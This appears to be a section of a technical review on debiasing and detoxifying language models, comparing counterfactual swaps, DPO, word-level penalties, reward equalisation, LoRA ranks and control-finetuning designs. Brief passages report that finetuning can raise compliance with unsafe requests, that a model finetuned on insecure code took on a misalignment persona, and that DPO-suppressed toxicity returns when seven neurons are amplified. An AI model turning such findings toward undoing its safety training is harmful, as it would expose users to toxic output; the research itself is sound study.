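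Even gender is harder to swap in languages such as Spanish and Hebrew than in English, and in English, changing "she" to singular "they" also changes the verb. Success with "he" and "she" is therefore poor evidence that swapping will work for other attributes. If a corpus contains too little text about Buddhists, adding real text about them is probably safer than replacing "Christian" with "Buddhist" in existing sentences.

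### Adding context to the swap

Even when swapped sentences are grammatical, training on them tends to damage a model's general language ability. Parihar and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the swapped sentences and the text the model originally learned from. Their method, Context-CDA, tries to narrow that difference by having Llama-3-8B-Instruct add context to the swapped sentences, here taken from news commentary. It then discards the 30% of sentences with the highest semantic entropy and finetunes a smaller model on the rest.

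Semantic entropy measures how uncertain a model is about meaning, as opposed to wording. A program samples several outputs for the same input and groups together those that imply one another. It adds up the probabilities within each group and calculates

SE ≈ −(1/N) × Σ log p(Cᵢ)

where N is the number of outputs and p(Cᵢ) is the probability of the group that output i belongs to. If ten outputs all mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0, however differently they are worded. If they split evenly between two equally likely meanings, it is 0.69, and if all ten mean different things and are equally likely, it is 2.30. Parihar and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that a sentence is too complex or ambiguous for the smaller model to learn from. Their description leaves it unclear whether the smaller model or the larger one generates the outputs.

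The paper gives exact results for two of its five models. For both bias scores, 50 is neutral. The language score measures how often a model prefers StereoSet's meaningful options to its senseless ones, and higher is better.

| Model | Training | StereoSet bias | CrowS-Pairs bias | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | None | 59.95 | 58.01 | 79.87 |
| BERT | Plain swaps | 58.55 | 54.96 | 68.41 |
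| BERT | Context-CDA | 57.75 | 53.43 | 78.67 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | None | 63.17 | 51.52 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2 | Plain swaps | 57.34 | 50.01 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2 | Context-CDA | 56.13 | 50.76 | 75.25 |

Context-CDA's main benefit is that it preserves more of the models' language ability. Plain swaps lowered BERT's language score by more than 11 points, while Context-CDA lowered it by about one. Its advantage in reducing bias is much smaller, at most 1.5 points. The paper says that Context-CDA is better on every bias measure, but on CrowS-Pairs, GPT-2 was closer to neutral with plain swaps. That result is little evidence for either method, because the difference is under one point on a fairly small test and GPT-2 was nearly neutral before any training.

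Parihar and colleagues plot the scores for DistilBERT, T5 and Llama-3.2-1B without listing them. They report that all three models had higher language scores with Context-CDA than with plain swaps, and that T5 showed an especially large improvement on CrowS-Pairs. In BERT and DistilBERT, Context-CDA overtook plain swaps on bias only after 75 to 85 passes through the data, so a shorter training run might have shown no advantage.

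The gains mostly disappeared when the researchers finetuned BERT and GPT-2 again for particular tasks. They measured how differently the models treated men and women when predicting occupations, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and rating how similar two sentences are. Context-CDA beat plain swaps only for BERT on sentence similarity and roughly tied with them in the other five comparisons. BERT also became more accurate at matching questions with answers, and its accuracy on sentiment and a second inference task was the same or slightly better.

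Both methods had a similar effect on GPT-2's choice of words. For each prompt, Parihar and colleagues took the 20 words most likely to follow it from a list of about 200 gendered words. Before training, the most common split was 7 male and 13 female words. After training with either method, it was 8 male and 12 female.

It is unclear how much the filter helps. Discarding 30% of the sentences generally worked better than discarding 20% or 40%, but not for BERT's StereoSet bias. The researchers also chose 30% using the same benchmarks they report results on, which tends to make a method look slightly better than it is. And because Llama rewrote every sentence, its fluent prose could have preserved the models' language scores regardless of the swaps. Finetuning another copy of each model on Llama's rephrasings of the unswapped sentences would separate the effect of the prose from the effect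 of changing the gender.

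## Training the model on the rewrites

Once researchers have a set of rewrites, they must choose a training objective (the quantity to maximize or minimize during training) and how many of the model's weights to update. Both choices affect how much toxicity or bias the training removes, even when the rewrites are the same.

### How plain finetuning lowers a toxic ending

Plain finetuning on content rewrites adjusts the weights to maximise

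Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is token number t of the acceptable ending, and the sum covers every token of every rewrite. The toxic ending doesn't appear in this formula, so training can lower its probability only indirectly.

Suppose a prompt has just three possible endings: a toxic one, its rewrite and some other harmless ending. The model gives each ending i a logit zᵢ and turns the logits into probabilities:

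P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The slope of log P(rewrite) is 1 − P(rewrite) with respect to the rewrite's logit and −P(i) with respect to the logit of any other ending i. A training step of size 1 adds these slopes to the logits.

| Ending | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.31 |
| Rewrite | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.46 |
| Other | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.23 |

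A second step lowers the toxic ending's probability to 0.19. That probability falls only because the rewrite's rises, and the other harmless ending becomes less probable for the same reason. The toxic ending's probability falls faster here because it started higher.

Competition between endings can even fail to lower the toxic ending's probability. If the toxic ending starts at 0.01 and the other harmless ending at 0.79, the same step lowers the toxic logit by only 0.01 and the other one by 0.79. The toxic ending's probability then rises slightly, to 0.012. Real models spread the remaining probability over many endings, which makes such a rise less likely. They also use the same weights for all prompts and endings, so a step on "She should work as a" changes the predictions for similar prompts too. Still, this case shows why training only on good examples may not remove a rare insult.

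### Training on both versions

Preference pairs put the toxic ending into the objective. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

L = −log σ(u), with u = β [log (P(rewrite) / P₀(rewrite)) − log (P(toxic) / P₀(toxic))]

P₀ is the original model's probability, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), and a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) gives the gradient. Each step raises log P(rewrite) and lowers log P(toxic), both with weight βσ(−u), which starts at β/2 and shrinks as the model learns to separate the two endings.

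With β = 1, one step in the example above adds 0.5 to the rewrite's logit, subtracts 0.5 from the toxic ending's and leaves the third unchanged. The probabilities become 0.33 for the toxic ending, 0.35 for the rewrite and 0.32 for the other ending, so the rewrite's gain no longer comes from the other ending. If the toxic ending starts at 0.01, its probability now falls to 0.005 instead of rising.

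The method has two weaknesses. The loss depends only on the difference between the endings, so it can fall even when both become less probable, as long as the toxic one's probability drops faster. The model also learns any consistent difference between the two versions besides toxicity. Ferrara and colleagues tested this by ending each answer in a dataset with a first name that signals gender and race, then simulating annotators who favoured some names. Before DPO, the model used each kind of name equally often. Afterwards, it used the favoured kind with a probability of 0.96.

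Their own method, which estimates each annotator's bias during training, removed 81% to 95% of this shift, but researchers have to name the attribute in advance. Making pairs from rewrites carries a similar risk. If the toxic versions mention lesbians and the rewrites say only "people", the model learns to avoid mentioning lesbians.

### What preference training changes inside a model

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) on 24,576 pairs of continuations. To make each pair, GPT-2 continued a Wikipedia sentence once normally and once while a classifier steered it towards toxic text. The toxic version was therefore the artificial one, whereas in most rewriting the non-toxic version is. Training lowered the average Perspective toxicity score on 1,199 especially difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts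 from 0.453 to 0.208, and raised perplexity only from 21.7 to 23.3.

They then looked for what had changed inside the model. Each layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons that each respond to a particular pattern in the model's internal state. When the pattern is present, the neuron adds a fixed vector to the state, which makes certain words more likely. Some of these vectors promote swearwords and insults. DPO barely changed these toxic vectors or any other part of the model, but many tiny changes across the layers shifted the internal state so that it activated the neurons that add them less.

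When Lee and colleagues multiplied the input patterns of seven toxic neurons by ten, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458 and perplexity did not worsen further. Training had made the model less likely to produce toxic text without removing its ability to do so.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) agree in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that the weights barely change, but they found that the toxic neurons explain only a small part of the drop in toxicity. They took the 256 most toxic neurons in each of four models and set their activity in the original model to its average level after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these neurons' activity, this should have removed most of the toxicity.

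| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the drop from toxic neurons | Perplexity before | Perplexity after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium (2019) | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% | 22 | 23 |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 0.507 | 0.191 | 17% | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B (2024) | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 100 | 172 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 7.0 | 14.7 |

The rest of the drop comes from small shifts in a very large number of neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of them push the output less towards toxicity and the others push it more, which leaves a net reduction.

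DPO raised GPT-2's perplexity only slightly but doubled Llama's. This may be because Yang and colleagues used Lee and colleagues' dataset for all four models, so three of them trained on text that GPT-2 had written. Pairs that contain the model's own statements may raise perplexity less.

None of these experiments compares preference pairs with ordinary finetuning. The closest comparison is the 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues. Preference pairs worked much better than ordinary finetuning for the model pretrained partly on 4chan posts, but hardly better for the model pretrained without them.

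### Penalising individual words

Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *CFL*, use counterfactuals to decide which words to penalise. "CFL" is short for "causally fair language". For each word in a collection of toxic and harmless posts, the method works as follows:

1. A program hides the word in a sentence, and a model such as BERT suggests replacements.
2. A toxicity classifier scores the original sentence and the versions with replacements.
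3. The difference between the original score and the average score of the replacements is the word's effect in that sentence.
4. The average effect over all sentences that contain the word is its causal score.

In one example, a sentence that calls a gender "stupid" has a toxicity score of 0.92. Replacing the word for the gender lowers the average score to 0.88, so that word's effect is 0.04. Replacing "stupid" lowers it to 0.05, an effect of 0.87. A method that only counted which words occur in toxic sentences would attribute the toxicity to both words. The scores for "women", "Black" and "Muslim" were all at most 0.11.

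The researchers then have a language model continue toxic prompts and finetune it to lower either the sum of the scores of the words it generates or the highest score. They alternate this with ordinary training on non-toxic text to keep the model fluent. The table shows toxicity probability over 25 continuations, using the better version for each model on non-toxic prompts.

| Model | Non-toxic prompts, before | Non-toxic prompts, after | Toxic prompts, before | Toxic prompts, after |
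|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (2019) | 0.179 | 0.108 | 0.978 | 0.968 |
| OPT (2022) | 0.237 | 0.120 | 0.966 | 0.966 |

The method roughly halved OPT's toxicity on harmless prompts but hardly changed it on toxic ones. Madhavan and colleagues describe their results as state of the art, but the published scores they cite for other methods come from different sets of prompts. Unmodified GPT-2 scored 0.179 in their test and 0.48 in the original one. In relative terms, their method lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability on harmless prompts by 40%, whereas further training on non-toxic documents lowered it by about half in Gehman and colleagues' experiment.

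A fixed score per word also can't detect harm that depends on context. "The woman should work as a nurse" contains no high-scoring word, and insinuations can also consist entirely of ordinary words. The approach is better suited to removing open insults without penalising the names of groups.

### Rewarding equal answers for different groups

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) apply group swaps to prompts in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They want a model to give equally good advice to a man and a woman who ask the same question, unless gender matters to the answer. They start from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares only answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't stop the model from treating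 the man and the woman differently.

One of their objectives adds a penalty for unequal average rewards:

½ (μ − μ′)²

where μ is the average reward for answers to one version of the prompt and μ′ is the average for the other. The difficulty is that the reward model is itself biased. It scored identical answers about 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a Black person, or a man instead of a woman. The researchers' best objective therefore swaps the gendered or racial words in the answers to one prompt and scores both sets of answers under the same prompt. Any remaining gap then comes from the answers.

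They tested this on Qwen3 4B (2025), which they had first finetuned on conversations that mention no people. Plain reinforcement learning made the answers more helpful but also more biased. The resulting model had the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, and three language models that judged the answers for equal treatment rated it lowest. The best new objective received the highest ratings and kept most of the gain in helpfulness.

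Bias still grew under every objective. When training also included prompts for which gender or race does matter, the DiscrimEval gap ended as large as with plain reinforcement learning. The method slows the growth in bias that reinforcement learning causes, but the experiment doesn't show that it can remove bias a model already has.

Demir and colleagues also tried penalising differences in the probability of each next token. This did well on multiple-choice tests but poorly in free text. When asked about the role of a "female change management executive", the model described a job centred on gender inclusion, whereas it described general leadership for a male executive. BBQ didn't reveal the problem, since its scores barely differed between the methods.

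### LoRA and its rank

All these objectives work with full finetuning or with LoRA. LoRA freezes each of the model's weight matrices W and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, limits how many independent directions the change to W can have. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full finetuning can change about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA trains 16,384 numbers at rank 2 (0.1% as many) and 524,288 at rank 64 (3.1%). B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

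LoRA mainly saves memory compared with full finetuning. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report by the AI company Thinking Machines, full finetuning usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it. LoRA also takes about two thirds as much computation per training step as full finetuning.

Das and colleagues argue that finetuning with LoRA at low ranks can leave a model toxic. They finetuned Llama 2 7B (2023) and OPT 1.3B (2022) on Tulu's positive rewrites, using LoRA at ranks 2, 4, 8, 32 and 64 as well as full finetuning. At low ranks, the models kept most of their toxic completions, while full finetuning removed most of them.

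They also measured how far each finetuned version of Llama 2 had moved from the original, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For next-token probabilities p from one model and q from another, this is Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The divergence grew with rank, and full finetuning produced a much larger one than LoRA at any rank. For "She should work as a", OPT finetuned at rank 2 predicted the same tokens as the original model, with similar probabilities. Das and colleagues conclude that low-rank models learn too little from the new data. But damage to the model can also cause a large divergence, so a large divergence alone isn't evidence of successful learning.

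The result was similar for race. Das and colleagues repeated the procedure on OPT 1.3B with their HONEST Race prompts, and finetuning at low ranks again left more toxic completions than full finetuning. They trained the model on rewrites for these same prompts, so the experiment doesn't test whether training on rewrites about gender also reduces toxicity about race.

In another experiment, Das and colleagues report that low ranks widen accuracy gaps between "majority" and "minority" groups. The groups are positive and negative texts, mostly film reviews, so the result bears less on social bias than the wording suggests. The pattern is also inconsistent. On balanced IMDb reviews, GPT-2's minority-group accuracy differed from full finetuning by 3.4 points at rank 2 and 0.8 at rank 64. For OPT on the balanced version of the other dataset, the difference was 0.3 points at rank 2 and 0.7 at rank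 64.

### Is the rank really to blame?

Das and colleagues ran each setting once, so they can't show how much the results vary by chance. They also report a single learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, for all the toxicity experiments, which may have put LoRA at a serious disadvantage.

Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with many learning rates and found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full finetuning. For runs under about 100 steps, the ratio was closer to 15. With the right rate, LoRA learned small and medium-sized datasets as well as full finetuning did. Thinking Machines' *lora primer* warns that people often keep the learning rate from full finetuning by mistake when they switch to LoRA.

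Das and colleagues' training runs were probably short. They made one pass through the data with 256 statements per step, so 100 steps would have required 25,600 rewrites, or five for each of 5,120 toxic completions. If a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ was about right for full finetuning, it was probably 10 to 15 times too low for LoRA. The large batches may also have hurt training. In Thinking Machines' tests on 10,000 examples, LoRA fell further behind full finetuning as the batch size grew, and a higher rank didn't help.

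A lack of capacity is a less likely explanation. Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters on Llama 3.1 8B. Thinking Machines cites estimates that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter and that memorising text takes about 1 bit per token. A rank-1 adapter could then store roughly 6 million tokens, while 25,600 rewrites of 20 tokens each contain about 500,000.

A low learning rate could also explain why the results improved with rank. Many programs divide the LoRA update by the rank, which makes the best learning rate nearly the same for every rank. Das and colleagues' formula does not include this division. Experiments in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) suggest that without it, lower ranks need higher learning rates when B starts at zero. A single rate would then have held back the lowest ranks most. This explanation depends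 on how Das and colleagues' software scaled the update.

Two other experiments from 2026 support this explanation without proving it. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, a small model learned to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. When each method had its own learning rate, LoRA averaged 84.45% accuracy and full finetuning 84.07%, over 15 runs each. The better rate raised LoRA's accuracy by 1.88 points and cut the standard deviation between its runs from 1.99 points to 0.65. A badly chosen rate can therefore make LoRA less accurate and less predictable, which is a particular problem for an experiment with one run per setting.

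*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares LoRA ranks in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model finetuned on insecure code. As in Das and colleagues' experiment, behaviour moved closer to that of full finetuning as the rank rose. But every rank-64 version also fitted the training data better than every rank-1 version, so the difference may come from how much each had learned. Comparing models that fit the rewrites equally well would help separate the effect of rank from that of the amount learned, much as Wang and colleagues matched their adapters to full finetuning on toxicity before comparing perplexity.

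Unlike Das and colleagues, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) found no consistent loss of fairness from LoRA in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*. They finetuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to detect hate speech, translate from Turkish and predict Yelp reviews, and finetuned image models to classify faces. Models finetuned with LoRA treated groups about as equally as fully finetuned models, and LoRA's rank made little difference. They repeated the classification experiments with five random seeds and checked that the LoRA models performed as well as the fully finetuned ones.

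This doesn't refute Das and colleagues, because Ding and colleagues chose tasks that don't teach a model to be fair. They asked whether LoRA adds unfairness as a side effect, while Das and colleagues asked whether it can remove existing toxicity. One of Ding and colleagues' translation results is consistent with both papers. Llama 2 finetuned on stereotyped translations showed less gender bias with LoRA than with full finetuning. If LoRA learned less from that data, it would also have learned less of the stereotype.

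Ding and colleagues also found that yes-or-no questions can be a misleading test of bias. They used such questions to find out which gender Llama 2 assumed for the writers of 50,000 reviews. The fully finetuned model answered "Yes" over 99% of the time, and the LoRA model answered "No" 99% of the time. Both models kept their preferred answer when the question was reversed, so the test measured their preference for a word rather than their assumptions about gender.

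Low rank may still limit how much toxicity finetuning can remove, but Das and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish the effect of low rank from that of a poorly chosen learning rate. A better test would use the same rewrites, tune the learning rate separately for each rank and for full finetuning, and repeat each setting several times.

### What to try first

Plain finetuning with LoRA is a sensible start for a few thousand content rewrites because it takes little compute and doesn't need a second version of each statement. LoRA should cover all the layers, since Thinking Machines found that it learned much less when applied only to the attention layers. A rank of 32 should be more than enough for so little text. If a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ suits full finetuning, reasonable rates to try for LoRA are 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.5 × 10⁻³, with batches of no more than 32 examples. The best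 setting is worth repeating with at least three random seeds, and each run needs a perplexity score as well as a toxicity score.

If toxic endings persist, the next step is to train on preference pairs, with the model's original statement as the rejected version. Full finetuning is justified if LoRA still does worse after a proper search for its learning rate. Equalising rewards across groups makes sense mainly for teams that already use reinforcement learning, since the method has shown a benefit there.

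## Checking that the rewrites caused the gain

A model that scores better after finetuning on rewrites may have improved because of the finetuning rather than the rewrites. Any further training changes a model's word probabilities, which changes its toxicity and bias scores.

### How finetuning alone changes the scores

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) used LoRA to finetune six small instruction-trained models on Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 ordinary requests and answers. They then gave each model 2,400 prompts, many of them severely toxic, and counted the outputs that a hate-speech classifier flagged. The share of flagged outputs rose in five of the six models, although Dolly isn't meant to contain toxic text. It rose from 1.1% to 8.8% in Gemma 2B (2024) and from 4.1% to 7.3% in Llama 3.1 8B (2024), but hardly changed in Llama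 2 7B (2023).

Finetuning can therefore hide the benefit of rewrites. Suppose researchers add rewrites to Dolly and Gemma 2B ends up with 4% toxic output. The rewrites seem harmful if the researchers compare this model with the original, even though it is less than half as toxic as the model finetuned on Dolly alone. Researchers can also wrongly credit rewrites with a gain that came from finetuning, because Wang and colleagues found that finetuning on clean text without rewrites can lower toxicity considerably.

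The effect is larger when the text is less familiar to the model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, finetuned Llama 3.2 1B (2024) on two sets of ordinary questions and answers. Afterwards, the model complied with many more of 440 unsafe requests. When they replaced the answers with the model's own, compliance rose much less. The new content or style seems to cause most of the increase, so a control text should be about as unfamiliar to the model as the rewrites.

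### The three-way comparison

A sound experiment compares the original model, a model after control finetuning (the same training on text without rewrites), and a model finetuned on the rewritten data. If S is the score on some test, the total change splits into two parts:

S(rewrites) − S(original) = [S(control) − S(original)] + [S(rewrites) − S(control)]

The first bracket is the effect of finetuning and the second is the effect of rewriting. This separation works only if the two finetuned models are trained with the same settings and on the same amount of text. Görge and colleagues also restricted their control text to sentences with gendered words, to match the subject of their group swaps. They found that only a few earlier studies of this kind included a control, and most compared the finetuned model only with the original.

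*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses a similar design for a different kind of bias. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) to reason in the same way whether or not a prompt contains a misleading cue. They trained a control model on the same number of tokens, using prompts without cues, and averaged the results over eight training runs.

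Content rewrites need a different control, because the same text without rewrites would consist of toxic statements. Training on those makes a model worse, as Gehman and colleagues showed with GPT-2, so almost any rewrite would seem to help by comparison. A fairer control is harmless text on other subjects by the same rewriter, which shows the effect of the rewriter's style. Researchers can test whether rewriting is necessary at all by training on the model's own clean endings for the same prompts.

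### Group swaps compared with control finetuning

Görge and colleagues ran the three-way comparison on Qwen3 0.6B (2025), Llama 3.2 1B (2024) and Llama 3.1 8B (2024). They used LoRA at rank 16 and made ten passes through the data. They trained one version of each model on the original text, one on plain word-list swaps, and one on checked swaps, which a language model could reject if they were ungrammatical or false. They trained a fourth version on text in which other researchers had replaced gendered words with neutral ones.

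They used six benchmarks. HellaSwag measures how often a model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and the other five measure bias or hurtful language. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on all of them except a test about occupations.

| Test | Best value | Original | Control finetuning | Plain swaps | Checked swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias | 0 | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
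| HONEST | 0 | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.5 | 0.641 | 0.603 | 0.631 | 0.625 |
| BBQ | 0 | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.600 | 0.536 | 0.540 | 0.546 |

The RedditBias score is a t-value. It is the average difference in how well the model predicts sentences about two groups, divided by the standard error of that difference. A negative value means bias against the targeted group. The score improved by 3.20 with checked swaps and by 3.59 with the control, plain finetuning. Plain finetuning therefore accounts for the whole gain, and the swaps contributed −0.39.

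This doesn't mean that the swaps increased bias. All three finetuned models have t-values between about −2 and 2, which is compatible with no difference between the groups except in very small samples. The two smaller models were already in that range before finetuning, so RedditBias could hardly show an improvement for them. A t-value also moves towards zero when a model's predictions become more erratic, even if the average difference between the groups stays the same.

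HellaSwag accuracy fell from 0.60 to about 0.54 with or without swaps, so the swaps didn't cause the loss. Llama 3.2 1B lost about three points in both conditions, and Qwen3 lost almost nothing.

Testing the three models on RedditBias, HONEST, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ gives 12 comparisons. Checked swaps scored better than the original model in nine of them, but better than control finetuning in only four. Many of the differences are tiny. The CrowS-Pairs scores are consistent with a set of 320 sentence pairs, in which case the gap between control finetuning and checked swaps in Llama 3.1 8B is only seven pairs. The published table gives the original versions of both Llama models the same BBQ score, 0.1123, so one may be a copying error.

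Some of these differences are probably small because the texts were so similar. The checked method changed only 16% of the sentences that mention gender. Görge and colleagues also suggest that their dataset of 18.7 million tokens may be too small to override what the models learned in pretraining. Llama 3 models were pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 800,000 times as many.

### An earlier survey with a similar result

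*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared five methods for reducing bias. One method trained models further on Wikipedia sentences with the groups swapped. Another trained them further on Wikipedia sentences without swaps but with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The dropout method is close to a control for the swaps, though not an exact one, because dropout may itself reduce bias.

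The two methods had almost the same effect on GPT-2 (2019). SEAT, in the table below, measures how strongly a model's internal representations link social groups to particular concepts.

| Test | Attribute | Original | With swaps | Without swaps, more dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT (0 is best) | Gender | 0.113 | 0.480 | 0.476 |
| | Race | 0.448 | 0.139 | 0.162 |
| | Religion | 0.376 | 0.138 | 0.134 |
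| CrowS-Pairs (50% is best) | Gender | 56.9% | 56.9% | 57.6% |
| | Race | 59.7% | 60.7% | 60.5% |
| | Religion | 62.9% | 51.4% | 52.4% |

Religion is the clearest case of an improvement that the swaps may not have caused. Training with swaps lowered the CrowS-Pairs score for religion by 11.4 points, but training without them lowered it by 10.5. The test has only 105 pairs about religion, so the difference amounts to a single pair. On StereoSet, the GPT-2 models trained with and without swaps also scored within a point of each other for all three attributes.

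The results for BERT (2018) were less uniform. Swaps lowered its CrowS-Pairs score for race more than dropout did (5.6 points versus 3.3), but dropout lowered its score for religion more than swaps did (7.6 points versus 2.9).

Meade and colleagues also warn that a model can score as less biased by becoming a worse language model. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 30.2 to 35.3 after training on gender swaps, so any improvement in its bias scores is harder to interpret. A control helps here too, by showing whether a model that has lost as much language ability also scores as less biased.

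### A test on which the swaps made a difference

The sixth benchmark in the experiments by Görge and colleagues has 20 prompts, such as "The nurse is a" and "The engineer is a". Half of the prompts name stereotypically female jobs and half name stereotypically male ones. Each model completes every prompt 100 times, and a program counts the gendered words. The imbalance score is how far the male or female share of these words is from one half.

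Llama 3.1 8B had an imbalance of 0.29 for stereotypically male jobs. This fell to 0.03 with checked swaps but was 0.30 with control finetuning, so finetuning alone can't explain the gain. With neutral wording, the imbalance fell only to 0.27.

The table converts the imbalances into the share of gendered words that were female, which also shows their direction.

| Model | Training | Stereotypically female jobs | Stereotypically male jobs |
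|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | None | 78% | 36% |
| | Control | 85% | 29% |
| | Plain swaps | 98% | 85% |
| | Checked swaps | 95% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | None | 73% | 25% |
| | Control | 72% | 19% |
| | Plain swaps | 88% | 59% |
| | Checked swaps | 87% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 71% | 21% |
| | Control | 60% | 20% |
| | Plain swaps | 85% | 64% |
| | Checked swaps | 74% | 47% |

The swaps made female words more common for both male and female jobs. This balanced the male jobs in the two Llama models but made the female jobs more stereotyped than they were after control finetuning. With plain swaps, all three models used mostly female words even for engineers and mechanics.

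Görge and colleagues attribute the overcorrection to their program turning men into women but never the reverse. In the earlier example of 100 sentences about engineers, swapping half of those with "he" raised the number with "she" from 20 to about 60. If 90 of 100 sentences about nurses already have "she", the same swap raises that number to 95, which is further from balance. Swapping half of all the sentences, in both directions, would give about 50 sentences with "she" for each job, but the researchers didn't test this.

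The swaps seem to have weakened the link between job and gender, as well as making female words more common overall. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between the two kinds of job was 50 percentage points before finetuning, 40 after control finetuning and 27 after checked swaps. Llama 3.2 1B shows a similar pattern, with differences of 48, 53 and 36 points. The difference also shrank in Qwen3, but the model's share for female jobs was so close to 100% that it had little room to rise.

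These results come from one training run per setting, but the 27-point difference between control and swaps on the male jobs is unlikely to be chance, especially as all three models changed in the same direction. The researchers had also removed about 13,500 sentences with strong stereotypes from the swapped text but not from the control text. These were under 3% of the sentences that mention gender, so removing them probably explains little of the change.

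### Swaps during pretraining

Trhlik and colleagues tested gender swaps in small BERT-like models that they trained from scratch. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the corpus 59% larger. As a control, they trained another model on the original corpus plus the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences. They compared the models after the same number of training steps, so a larger corpus didn't mean more training.

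Adding swapped sentences and duplicating random ones reduced performance on grammar and basic knowledge by about the same amount, but only the swaps clearly reduced bias on the average of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Duplication produced a small part of the reduction. Four runs with swaps, each using a different random seed, gave similar results. The researchers plot these results without exact figures, so the share of the reduction that duplication explains is uncertain.

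The control could be stricter. All the added sentences in the swapped corpus mention gender, but some of the random duplicates don't. Duplicating the gendered sentences unchanged would show whether the benefit comes from balance or just from more text about men and women.

In the model trained on the original corpus, bias appeared early and then grew steadily. The swaps prevented most of that growth. Lu and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2018. When they swapped every gendered word on their list, their language model's bias rose briefly at the start of training and then stayed near zero.

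Trhlik and colleagues also ran Qian and colleagues' trained rewriter over the corpus to change the gender or race of people in the text. This reduced bias more than word-list swaps did and slightly improved performance. They suggest that the rewriter may also have tidied up badly written sentences. They did not compare against a corpus that the same rewriter had paraphrased without changing anyone's group, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from the swaps.

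### When the control explains the gain

Control finetuning explained most of the apparent gain when researchers finetuned an existing model and used a general bias test. It didn't explain the gain on the occupation prompts or in the models trained from scratch.

The stage of training is probably the main reason for the difference. A finetuned model has to unlearn the original imbalance from a comparatively tiny dataset, while a model trained from scratch on swapped text never learns it. The choice of test can't fully explain the difference, because CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet showed a clear effect in the small models but almost none in GPT-2.

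In finetuned models, the choice of test seems to matter more. The occupation prompts measure the words that the swaps change, whereas HONEST measures hurtful completions and BBQ tests whether a model guesses when it lacks information. There is little reason to expect that replacing "he" with "she" would reduce insults or guessing.

The experiments also differ in swap direction, since the small models were trained on swaps in both directions and Llama and Qwen3 on one-sided swaps. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can only guess at their relative importance. A useful next experiment would be to repeat the finetuning of Llama 3.1 8B with swaps in both directions.

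### Seeds, length and judges

Even with a control, a difference between two finetuned models may be due to chance. Fraser and colleagues finetuned each model five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 1B fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another.

A range of 0.09 over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04. If researchers compare one control run with one run on rewrites, the standard error of the difference is 0.04 × √2, or almost 0.06. A gap of 0.10 could then easily be due to chance. With five runs of each, the standard error falls to about 0.025, and the same gap would be convincing.

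Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, offer a method for analysing repeated runs. They trained 25 copies of BERT with different seeds, and further sets of 25 with group swaps. Applied to rewrites, the method works as follows:

1. Pair each model trained on rewrites with a control that has the same seed and starting point.
2. Draw a new set of pairs at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and do the same with the test items.
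3. Calculate the average difference between rewrites and control.
4. Repeat the draw many times. If nearly all the differences favour the rewrites, the gain is unlikely to depend on a lucky seed or a few unusual test items.

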